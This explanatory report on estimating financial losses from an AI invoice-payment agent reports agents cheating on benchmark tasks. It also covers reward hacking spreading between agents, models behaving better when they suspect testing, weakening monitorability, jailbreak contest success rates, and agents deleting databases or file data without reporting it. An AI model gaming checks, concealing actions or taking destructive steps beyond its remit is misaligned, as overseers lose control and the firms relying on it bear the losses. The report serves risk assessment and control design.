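Even a complete loss record does not show whether money can cover each harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agent harm has no equivalent of capital because different harms lack a common unit, controls cannot replace one another, and harm can be irreversible. They write that choosing a rate of exchange between an exposed password and a broken rule "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They would set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

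In risk theory, adding an amount of cash m to a firm's position X lowers its measured risk ρ by the same amount, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m. The controls on an agent don't offset risk at a constant rate like this. In a simulation with invented figures, Nagaraj and Lee found that the first units of human review each lowered the 99% value at risk by about $4,056, while the last lowered it by only $589. A better ability to reverse actions could not make up for missing review, because the worst losses in the simulation were irreversible.

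Nagaraj and Lee turn the point about irreversibility into a theorem. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least θ dollars and has probability p in a session. If the firm relies only on detecting and reversing bad actions, then its expected shortfall at confidence level τ satisfies

ES ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)).

If the bound exceeds what the firm will accept, no amount of detection or reversal is enough, and the firm must make the action impossible. In the paper's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.0059 and τ is 99%, which gives a bound of about $29,700. The firm accepts only $2,500.

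The proof assumes that only prevention, not review, can stop the irreversible action. Under that assumption, even perfect detection and reversal would remove only the recoverable losses. The conclusion is thus largely built into the assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee partly acknowledge when they call the result a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged. However, a person who must approve a payment before it leaves the bank can stop it. If review blocks a share q of such actions, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q.

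Prevention still matters in their example even without the assumption. Their simulated shortfall from irreversible events is about $148,000, well above the theoretical minimum, so review would have to block more than 98% of these events to bring it under $2,500. In the same chapter, they model review that blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. These figures are invented, but a busy reviewer may well miss more than 2% of harmful actions.

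The theorem also helps to show where a payment cap is enough. A per-action cap that software enforces is a form of prevention, because it blocks any larger payment and so reduces the worst single loss. No comparable cap exists for an email with a confidential file attached.

### Putting a price on irreversible authority

Chen instead puts a charge on irreversible authority. In *Foundations*, Chen compares the risk of an action with the risk of its safe default, and charges the difference under the worst of the models the firm considers plausible. The authority premium is the extra charge for letting the agent take an irreversible action. Chen proves that this premium is above zero when the action can lose more than its safe default, nothing done afterward can close the gap, and the firm's risk measure reflects the difference.

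An action can have a positive premium without raising the total capital required. Suppose an agent may already take an action with a measured risk of $500,000, and the firm adds an irreversible one with a risk of $300,000. The new action has a premium, but the requirement stays at $500,000 because Chen bases it on the single riskiest action available. This calculation covers one decision at a time and leaves out the chance that the agent takes both actions in the same year, so a firm with an annual limit still has to count the second action's risk.

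The theorem shows that the premium is above zero but doesn't give its size. It also assumes the loss is already a single number, so it does not address the objection about units. Chen and Nagaraj and Lee therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a firm can charge for a risk without being able to repair the harm.

Banks already convert many harms into money. The Basel event types include privacy breaches, discrimination and injuries to staff, and banks record what these cost them in fines, settlements and compensation. A firm that accepts separate limits for different harms still puts a relative value on those harms, whether or not it means to. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, relaxing the data limit by one unit saves 0.48 units of spending on controls, and relaxing the compliance limit by one unit saves 0.30.

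A firm can pay much less than the harm its agent causes. If an agent leaks the bank details of 1,000 people and no regulator acts, the recorded loss may be close to zero. The Basel definition of operational risk also excludes damage to reputation, and the firm may pay a settlement years after setting its limit. Pricing therefore works for harms that lead to frequent and predictable costs. For other harms, the firm should limit the number of actions, often to zero, and treat any money estimate as a minimum.

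### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

The firm can now decide which of the agent's actions a money limit covers.

| Action | Chen's class | Does a money limit cover it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a known supplier | Low or high monetary | Yes | The agent pays within its caps and drafts the rest |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Modifying write | No | None allowed; the agent drafts the change |
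| Deleting records | Destructive, or modifying write with a backup | No | None allowed; the agent logs a request |
| Emailing a supplier | External commitment | No | Standard notices up to a daily count; drafts for everything else |

A money limit works for payments to known suppliers because each payment has an amount. For a supplier to count as known, a person must have approved both the supplier and its bank account. Otherwise the agent could make any payee known by adding it to the list.

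Changing bank details could cost more than any other action in the table, even though it looks harmless there. Suppose a large supplier sends 270 average-sized invoices a month, worth about $400,000 in total, and a forged letter persuades the agent to change the account number. The per-action cap would stop none of the later payments, because each would be of normal size and go to an approved name. The supplier might not complain for a month, by which time the loss would be well above the $250,000 the firm accepts. Contrary to the assumption behind Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, detection would help here, because the loss builds up over many payments and finding the change after a week would limit it to about $100,000. Prevention is still better, because suppliers rarely change banks and a person can confirm each change by calling a number the firm already has on file.

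Deleting a record moves no money, and the resulting loss may appear only when an auditor or a court asks for the record. A tested backup makes the deletion reversible only if the agent cannot delete the backup too. An agent does not need to delete anything to pay invoices, so the firm loses little by removing the permission to delete.

Emails need to be divided further by type. A free-text message could reveal one supplier's prices to another or promise early payment, and no one can recall it once the supplier has read it. A payment notice carries far less risk if a person has approved the wording and the software takes the address from the supplier's file. The firm can let the agent send up to 250 payment notices a day, somewhat more than its 200 payments, and have it save every other message as a draft.

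## Estimating how often the agent causes a loss

Paying known suppliers is the only action that the money limit covers, so the firm needs a loss frequency for it. This is the number of loss events divided by the number of payments in which one could have happened. For agents, the number of payments is often harder to get. Insurers would normally supply both numbers from their claims. But Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had no claims history when they proposed insuring agents' work in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, so they tested their prices on simulated customers and recorded coding sessions.

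### Where a rate can come from

| Source | What the firm counts | Is the number of actions known? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Failures on tasks that a tester wrote | Yes | The tasks are not the firm's invoices |
| Supervised pilot | Errors that reviewers catch before payment | Yes | Few payments, and reviewers miss some errors |
| Shadow running | Differences from what staff did with the same invoices | Yes | The agent's actions have no consequences |
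| Production logs | Errors that someone finds after payment | Yes | They exist only after release |
| Public incident database | Failures that someone chose to report | No | Nobody knows how many tasks went well |

Public databases cannot supply a rate, because the number of tasks behind their reports is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions. That would be one destructive action in about 1,600 tasks if the users behind the reports had run a million tasks, but one in about 1.6 million if they had run a billion.

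More careful collections have the same gap. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to the current databases is voluntary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its compilers' own evaluations, but leaves out some of the cheating attempts found there. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) bases its scores for the likelihood and impact of AI failures on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. A likelihood based on such records partly reflects how many people use a product and how readily they complain. The databases are still useful as lists of things that can go wrong. Xu and colleagues, for example, use 10,037 security incidents to check that their categories of loss are complete.

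In shadow running, the agent processes the same live invoices as the staff, but the software discards the agent's payments. The firm then compares the agent's decisions with the staff's. Muhammad and colleagues mention a precedent in medicine, "silent trials" that simulate the use of an AI system in a clinic before its full release. Three months of shadow running would cover 12,500 invoices without putting any money at risk. Someone has to settle each disagreement, because the clerk is sometimes wrong. The comparison also misses errors that the clerk and the agent both make, and failures that happen only when money moves. For example, a bank timeout can make the software send a payment twice, but this cannot happen in shadow running because the software never contacts the bank.

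Production logs record everything the agent does, but not what it should have paid. Suppliers complain quickly about a missing payment but may not report a duplicate, so a firm that relies on complaints will undercount the errors that cost it money. It can correct for this by having someone check a random sample of payments, perhaps 1,000 a year.

Data from other firms helps only if their agents do similar work. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite number of past sessions can support a price when the agent has a defined role, with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, because the sessions are then comparable. Their result gives no such number for a general-purpose agent. A narrow role therefore makes an agent's error rate easier to measure, and it also reduces the damage the agent can do.

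### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

Benchmarks offer the most precise-looking numbers. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

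At these rates, an agent processing 50,000 invoices a year would cause between 400 and 31,400 incidents. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because the test scenarios give an agent a chance to take a harmful shortcut and most invoices don't. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The benchmark also leaves out honest mistakes, such as misreading a decimal point, which probably account for most of an invoice agent's errors. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the test rate. The tracker is more useful for choosing a model, since the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best.

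Test rates also depend on who or what counts the cases. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, describes its counts as what its tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one.

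A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would at work, which would make the test rate too low. A tester can look for signs of suspicion in the text the model writes while planning, but such checks may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The problem is probably smaller for an invoice pilot than for an artificial test, because real invoices arriving through the usual software give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. A firm can reduce the clues further by keeping words like "pilot" and "test" out of the agent's instructions and account names.

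Hsu and colleagues want every test result to include a description of how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data, permissions and response times. The person setting the limit can then see where to expect bias, though the description doesn't remove it.

### What three errors in 2,000 payments can support

The firm's best evidence is its own pilot, which had three errors in 2,000 payments. That gives an estimated error rate of 0.15%, or 75 errors a year, but the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few errors.

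A confidence bound measures the uncertainty. If errors are rare and independent, the number in a pilot follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random counts. The 95% upper bound is the expected count μ at which a pilot of this size would have only a 5% chance of producing three errors or fewer:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.05, which gives μ = 7.75.

An expected 7.75 errors in 2,000 payments is a rate of 0.39%, or about 194 errors a year. The matching lower bound is about 20 errors a year, so the pilot is consistent with any number between the two.

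At $1,500 each, 194 errors would cost $291,000. The firm will accept a loss of $250,000 only once in 1,000 years, and on this evidence it cannot rule out losing more than that in an average year. The earlier estimate of a one-in-1,000-year loss from ordinary errors, about $155,000, assumed the error rate was exactly 0.15%. Uncertainty about the rate adds more to the possible loss than bad luck in a particular year does.

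At this stage, checking more payments can quickly lower the upper bound. If the firm doubled the pilot to 4,000 payments and found six errors, its best estimate would still be 75 errors a year, but the upper bound would fall to 148, or $222,000. With 30 errors in 20,000 payments, the bound would be about 102 errors. A few more weeks of checking could therefore justify a noticeably larger budget, so the firm can easily put a dollar value on the extra checking.

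The calculation also assumes that the reviewers caught every error. If they caught only 80%, the best estimate rises from 75 to 94 a year and the upper bound from 194 to 242. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate by mixing wrong proposals in with the agent's real ones and blocking the wrong ones before they take effect. They also suggest recording how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal and how long they take, since a reviewer who approves each payment in two seconds is probably not reading the invoice.

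The mix of invoices in a pilot matters as much as their number, and managers tend to start with easy, familiar suppliers. Suppose the 2,000 payments were all domestic, while 5% of the year's invoices are in foreign currencies and the agent gets 2% of those wrong. The domestic invoices would produce about 71 errors a year and the foreign ones another 50, for a total of 121. The firm should sample each type of invoice separately and weight the results by annual volume.

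### Severe errors that the pilot never showed

Suppose the three errors were all small, and the firm most fears a large payment to the wrong company, which never happened in the pilot. If such an error has probability p on each payment, the chance of n payments without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 2,000 payments without such an error, the upper bound is 0.15%, which again means up to 75 a year.

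Unlike the estimate for ordinary errors, this 75 is an upper bound on something that may never happen. Still, 75 severe errors at $20,000 each would cost $1.5 million, six times what the firm accepts. The firm would need about 150,000 payments without a severe error, three years' volume, to show with 95% confidence that such errors happen less than once a year on average. If one severe error occurred in that time, it would need about 237,000 payments.

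Software engineers met this difficulty long ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and asked what kind of evidence could establish that a program meets them. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability. They show that the probability of its running for a further time t without failure is

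t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After any failure-free period, the chance of another equally long one is therefore 50%. An engineer who wanted a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

The same formula works with payments in place of hours. After 2,000 payments without a severe error, the chance that the next 50,000, a year's volume, will also be free of them is 2,000/52,000, or about 4%. After 150,000 it is 75%. The firm would need 950,000 clean payments, or 19 years' volume, to be 95% sure of a clean year. This is far more than the rule of three requires, because an agent that averages one severe error a year satisfies that rule but has a clean year only 37% of the time.

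The gap Littlewood and Strigini describe is several orders of magnitude wide. They accept that people can argue about how to represent an observer with no opinion, but no such choice closes the gap. The only way to finish with high confidence after a short test is to start with high confidence, which then needs its own justification. A good record with earlier systems provides only limited support. If all n earlier projects succeeded, the expected chance of success for the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a firm with ten well-behaved agents could give the eleventh a 92% chance of behaving well. This estimate assumes the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

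A pilot that produced an error can't be treated as error-free once the cause is fixed, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time afterward. Testing also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. In one command and control system they examined, after 40 failures the test time needed was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

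They thought accurate predictions were often possible for more modest targets, and the invoice agent's ordinary errors fit that case well. For severe errors, the firm should assume that the model will change before there are enough clean payments to prove that such errors are rare. The firm therefore has to block those errors or limit their size.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

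A pilot records only whether each payment was right or wrong, so a payment that nearly went wrong counts the same as a safe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test case. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same input, so they estimate the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many outputs or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A query that the model handles correctly 999 times in 1,000 then counts as a small risk.

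Most of the danger at scale comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the method forecasts how high these will go as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

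log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b,

where a and b come from fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The firm can extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm runs 1,000 test invoices many times each in a copy of its system. The one-in-100 invoice goes wrong 0.1% of the time and the one-in-1,000 invoice 1% of the time. The line through just these two points gives a failure rate of about 4.6% for the one-in-10,000 invoice and about 10% for the worst of a year's 50,000 invoices, far above the rate for any invoice in the test.

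Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across the whole deployment, the typical error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

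The method clearly beats the alternative tested, but a tenfold error is large for a spending limit. If the forecast is one severe error a year, the true rate could be one a decade or ten a year. The firm would get more from examining the ten riskiest invoices, finding what they have in common and sending invoices of that type to a person.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, assumed that queries in deployment would be of the same kind as those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Running the model repeatedly cannot reveal a fault outside it, such as surrounding software that sends a payment twice. Running one invoice 1,000 times is also no substitute for running 1,000 different invoices, because repeating a test does not add the types of invoice it lacks.

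### Errors that arrive together

The bounds calculated from the pilot are valid only if errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three pilot errors came from one supplier's new invoice layout. The firm would then have seen only one cause. The 95% upper bound for one cause in 2,000 payments is 4.74 causes, or about 119 a year. If each cause produced three errors, that would be 356 errors a year, compared with the 194 calculated earlier.

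Clusters also make a short pilot misleading. At normal volume, 2,000 payments take only ten working days. An agent might make errors only on bad days, averaging three such days a year and getting 25 payments wrong on each. It would average 75 errors a year, but a ten-day pilot would have an almost 90% chance of missing every bad day and showing no errors. The agent's one-in-1,000-year loss would be about $375,000, from ten bad days in one year, compared with $155,000 if the same errors were spread out at random.

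An agent's failures can cluster for two reasons. One bad instruction or faulty update affects every payment until someone notices, and an agent that consults records of earlier work can repeat the mistakes in them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating on an automated check spreads. Among agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier work. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Wrong payments may not spread the way cheating does, but an invoice agent that looks up how it handled a supplier last month could easily copy its own mistake.

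The firm can check its own data for clusters of errors. If errors are independent, the variance of the daily error count should be close to its average, and a much larger variance means that errors are clustered. The firm should also spread the pilot's 2,000 payments over three months, to include month-ends and at least one software update, and count distinct causes as well as errors.

None of this shows how often the misdirected day would happen. The example gave it a 1% chance a year, and the firm would need about 300 years without such a day to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher. The 1% is therefore a judgment, and the firm should record who made it and why.

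### Errors that an attacker chooses

Past rates predict future rates even less reliably for fraud, because a fraudster decides when to try, which invoice to forge and how often to repeat what works. A pilot that nobody attacked provides no evidence about how the agent would handle an attack.

Attack contests give some idea of the success rate per attempt. In a 2025 challenge that Gray Swan ran with AISI, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even 0.3% offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying, and sending an invoice costs almost nothing. A thousand independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

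The firm should therefore estimate separately how many attacks are attempted each year and how likely each one is to succeed. It may know the number of attempts from its fraud records. With 40 forged invoices a year and a success rate of 0.3%, it would expect one successful fraud about every eight years. If fraudsters learned that an agent was paying the bills and sent 1,000 forgeries a year, the firm would expect three successful frauds a year at the same success rate.

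The contest rates are only a rough guide to the second part. The attackers tried to cause many kinds of harmful behaviour, few of which resemble paying a forged invoice. They could also fail repeatedly without consequences, whereas a fraudster who fails a few times may find the supplier's account frozen. But a fraudster can earn far more from a single invoice than the 2025 contest paid for each success, which was less than $3 out of $171,800 in total prizes.

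The number of fraud attempts also depends on the limit the firm is trying to set. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays anything under $5,000 without review, they will send invoices for $4,900. A pilot that ended before anyone outside the firm knew the cap would include none of these invoices.

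## Estimating how large the losses can be

A firm estimates frequency by counting errors, whatever their size. Severity is harder to estimate because the few very large losses that matter most may be missing from the firm's records. If the pilot's three errors cost $90, $300 and $1,100, the firm learns roughly what an ordinary mistake costs and almost nothing about a $200,000 one. The calculations so far avoided this difficulty by assuming that every error costs $1,500, the value of an average invoice.

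### What a heavy tail does to an average

Analysts often describe loss sizes with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. It needs two numbers, the median loss m and the log standard deviation σ, which is the standard deviation of the losses' natural logarithms. The average loss is then

m × e^(σ²/2).

If the median loss is $400, the average loss is about $660 when σ is 1, $2,960 when σ is 2, and $36,000 when σ is 3. Rare large losses account for the difference.

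When σ is 2, 84% of losses are smaller than the average, and the largest 1% make up 37% of the total cost. A sample of 75 losses has a 47% chance of including none of that largest 1%. The sample average is therefore below the true average about two-thirds of the time, and occasionally far above it.

The Pareto distribution has an even heavier tail. Above a minimum loss x₀, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

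(x₀ / x)^α.

Under a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, doubling the amount halves the chance of exceeding it, however large the amount is. Under a lognormal distribution, the chance eventually falls faster. The Pareto average is α × x₀ / (α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the average of a growing sample never settles. Some fits to banks' losses have given α values in this range.

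A small sample cannot show which distribution is right. In the lognormal example with σ of 2, 5% of losses exceed $10,700, or about four in a sample of 75. Near that amount, the lognormal tail falls at almost the same rate as a Pareto tail with α of 1. Four losses are too few to show whether losses above $10,700 instead follow a Pareto distribution with α of 1.1, which would raise the average loss from $2,960 to about $7,000.

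A firm can limit the effect of this uncertainty by capping the size of a single loss. If no loss could exceed the $2 million daily limit on the agent's bank login, the average would fall from $7,000 to about $3,800. The difference comes from the portion of losses above $2 million, which the bank would not let the agent pay.

### Fitting the invoice agent's errors

The firm has too few agent errors to fit a distribution, so it starts with its staff's errors. Suppose staff made 75 mistaken payments in the years when they did the work, with a median gross loss of $400 and a log standard deviation of 2.0. The fitted average loss is then about $2,960 per error. The agent is expected to make 75 errors in a single year, so its expected annual loss is about $222,000. This is nearly twice the earlier estimate of $112,500, and most of the $250,000 that the firm is willing to exceed only once in 1,000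 years.

The standard error of the log standard deviation, σ, is about σ / √(2n), where n is the number of losses. For 75 losses it is 2.0 / √150, or 0.16, which gives a 95% range for σ of 1.68 to 2.32. The table shows what this range means in dollars if the median stays at $400.

| Log standard deviation | Average error | One error in 100 exceeds | One error in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | $1,640 | $20,000 | $72,000 |
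| 2.00 | $2,960 | $42,000 | $193,000 |
| 2.32 | $5,900 | $88,000 | $520,000 |

The largest of 75 such losses would typically be about $45,000, so every figure in the last column is larger than any loss the firm is likely to have seen. The median is also uncertain, and allowing for both uncertainties, the average error could cost between $1,350 and $6,500. At the upper figure, 75 errors a year would cost about $485,000.

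These ranges also assume that the records are complete. If staff never recorded errors below $100, about a quarter of the errors would be missing. An analyst who fitted a lognormal distribution to the rest would find a log standard deviation of about 1.5 and estimate the one-in-1,000 error at $86,000 instead of $193,000. The estimate falls because the recorded losses vary less without the small ones, which makes the fitted tail thinner. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the reporting threshold, but not if it varied with how busy the staff were.

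### Whether agents make the same mistakes as people

Staff needed a second approval to pay more than $25,000, so their error records may be missing large errors that the second person stopped. An agent that works without that approval could make larger errors even if it misreads invoices no more often than a clerk does.

Agents may also fail in ways that clerks rarely do, such as making a payment without knowing roughly how much is in the account. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent that the OpenAI engineer Nik Pash had built to trade cryptocurrency, tried to send a stranger a small donation and instead sent its entire holding of one token. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the value at $441,000. SolanaFloor reports Pash's account that a session had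 crashed and that, when he restarted the agent, it no longer had its wallet balance in context.

Estimates of even this public loss differ. A CoinDesk report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives $450,000, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives roughly $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for about $40,000, and after the price rose they were worth almost $550,000. The sale price is probably closest to the owner's real loss, because the owner would have had the same trouble finding buyers. A firm whose agent handles anything without a stable price should decide how to value losses before any occur.

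Deleted data is even harder to value. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the company's cloud provider let the same command wipe the backups. The founder first reported that three months of reservations were gone, but *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company recovered its data two days later. None of these accounts gives a dollar figure, and an estimate made before the recovery would have been far higher than one made after it.

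It can also be unclear whether a loss should be attributed to the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case from October 2026 in which an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup had also failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

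Losses that build up slowly rarely make the news. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. An incident list would probably have missed this loss because no single sale was disastrous.

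A handful of cases, most of them public because they were dramatic, is not enough to estimate a severity distribution. But in the two best-documented cases, the size of the loss depended more on what the agent could access than on its task. Lobstar Wilde meant to give a small tip and gave away everything it held, and the PocketOS agent was doing routine work when it deleted the database. The loss from a clerk's error is more often in proportion to the invoice. The largest loss that each tool permits is therefore a better guide to an agent's worst errors than a curve fitted to staff mistakes.

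The firm can compare the agent's ordinary errors with its staff's directly, though not very precisely. At the pilot's rate, three months of shadow running would produce about 19 errors. With that few, the firm could be confident of a difference only if the agent's median error were almost three times the staff's, or about a third of it. The firm starts with the staff figures and replaces them as the agent's own errors accumulate.

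### Borrowing other firms' losses

Banks with too few large losses of their own use pooled data, such as the losses that members of ORX, an association of banks, share anonymously. These pools usually leave out small losses. A threshold of $20,000 would exclude about 97% of the errors in the invoice firm's fitted distribution. Publicly reported losses are even more selective, because journalists and courts mostly deal with large cases. The average reported loss is therefore larger than a typical error. Anonymous records also rarely describe the controls that were in place.

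The firm then has to adjust other companies' losses for size. Losses usually grow more slowly than revenue, since a company ten times as large mostly pays more invoices, not invoices ten times the size. Suppose a company with ten times the firm's revenue lost $500,000 to one misdirected payment. Dividing by ten gives $50,000, which is probably too low. If losses grew with the cube root of revenue, the equivalent loss would be about $232,000. For a payment error, it would be better to compare the two companies' payment sizes and approval limits, if the firm can find them out.

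Cyber losses are a plausible substitute because they involve software, automation and data, but the public collection by Xu and colleagues is much more informative about leaks than about wrong payments. They classified 93.1% of its 10,037 security incidents as exposure of private data or secrets. Many laws require companies to disclose such breaches, but few require them to disclose a duplicate payment. Xu and colleagues also gathered 31 public losses to check the scale of their estimates. These range from $812, for wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to $2.3 billion, for the 2024 attack on the payments company Change Healthcare. Only two of the 31 concern finance.

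A common way to estimate losses from breach data is to multiply the number of exposed records by a cost per record. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* uses $150 per record for an agent that can read 500,000 personal records, which gives a loss of $75 million. This assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of records, but in large breaches it does not. Equifax's $575 million settlement for its 2017 breach, which affected about 147 million people, comes to about $4 a person. That excludes Equifax's own recovery costs, but adding them would not bring the figure close to $150. The $75 million is better read as a high estimate for a leak of all 500,000 records than as an average.

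### Asking people who know the process

When firms don't have enough loss records, they hold scenario workshops, in which staff who know a process describe a severe but plausible event and estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. Participants tend to think of whatever went wrong recently, and their estimates drift toward the first number anyone mentions. Managers also have a reason to prefer low estimates, because a high one could mean losing a useful agent.

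The best way to avoid guessing the total loss in the workshop is to calculate it from parts that someone can check. For the changed bank details, these are the supplier's monthly invoices and the time it takes to complain about missing payments. The firm can look up how quickly suppliers have complained before. If a day's payments are misdirected, the loss is the total of those payments. Neither event resembles the staff's 75 errors, so the firm keeps both as separate scenarios and doesn't rely on the fitted tail to include them.

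Writing out the parts of an estimate also exposes mistakes that a board could not find if it saw only the final range. In another illustrative example from the FAIR Institute, an agent checks 500 vendors a day and sends a damaging email after 0.5% of the checks. The institute counts this as 2.5 emails a week and puts the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million. But 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 emails a day. At the stated cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per email, the loss over a year of 250 working days would be between $31 million and $156 million.

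In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version of structured expert judgement, each expert separately gives a median and a range for the unknown quantity and for a set of test questions whose answers the organiser knows. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges on the test questions were narrow but still contained the right answers about as often as they should. This helps with overconfidence, the usual fault, since most people's 90% ranges contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. The test questions must resemble the real one, because an expert who can estimate last year's duplicate payments may have no special insight into an agent's worst failure.

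When errors have a heavy tail, small differences between experts can also greatly change the estimated average error. Suppose two experts agree that the median error is $400, but one thinks that 5% of errors exceed $10,000 and the other thinks that 5% exceed $20,000. Under a lognormal distribution, the first answer implies an average error of about $2,700 and the second about $6,800. The firm should run the later calculations with each answer instead of averaging them at the start.

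### Turning tool-use records into dollar losses

An agent's logs record every tool call, so a firm could also estimate losses from what the agent did, before anyone knows the outcome. Xu and colleagues propose doing this with fixed rules rather than a language model as judge, so that an insurer or a customer can inspect each step.

Software first sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a financial transaction. It then scores the call on five properties: how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it in the logs. The irreversibility score is multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so a call that only reads data scores zero overall because it has nothing to reverse. A committed payment gets 0.90 for irreversibility and a permanent deletion gets 1.00.

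The risk score R for a whole session is 0.6 times the average score plus 0.4 times the average of the highest fifth, which keeps one dangerous action from disappearing among many safe ones. A curve turns R into a probability of loss,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

The expected loss is p times the severity, which depends on the type of task and the customer's assets. Assets average $2,000 for a customer who only looks things up and $250,000 for one running financial operations. The last step subtracts any amount the insurance would not cover and discounts losses that the logs do not clearly link to the agent.

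In the worked example, a coding agent repairs a program's handling of dates and then rewrites the records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the repair scores 0.081 and the rewriting scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate an R of 0.290 and a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. However, they use the single highest score for the second part of R, instead of the average of the highest fifth. The highest fifth of ten actions is two actions, which average 0.351. Using that average is a change few customers would notice, but it lowers the expected loss by 40%, to about $3,800.

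Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 sessions. A single price for every customer differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the customer, the task and the log differed by $569. Much of the improvement comes from the design of the simulation, which gives each session a hidden probability of failure and generates both the log scores and the "true" loss from it, with only a little noise in the scores. Real logs contain much less information. On 5,000 real coding sessions, the method ranked a failed session above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

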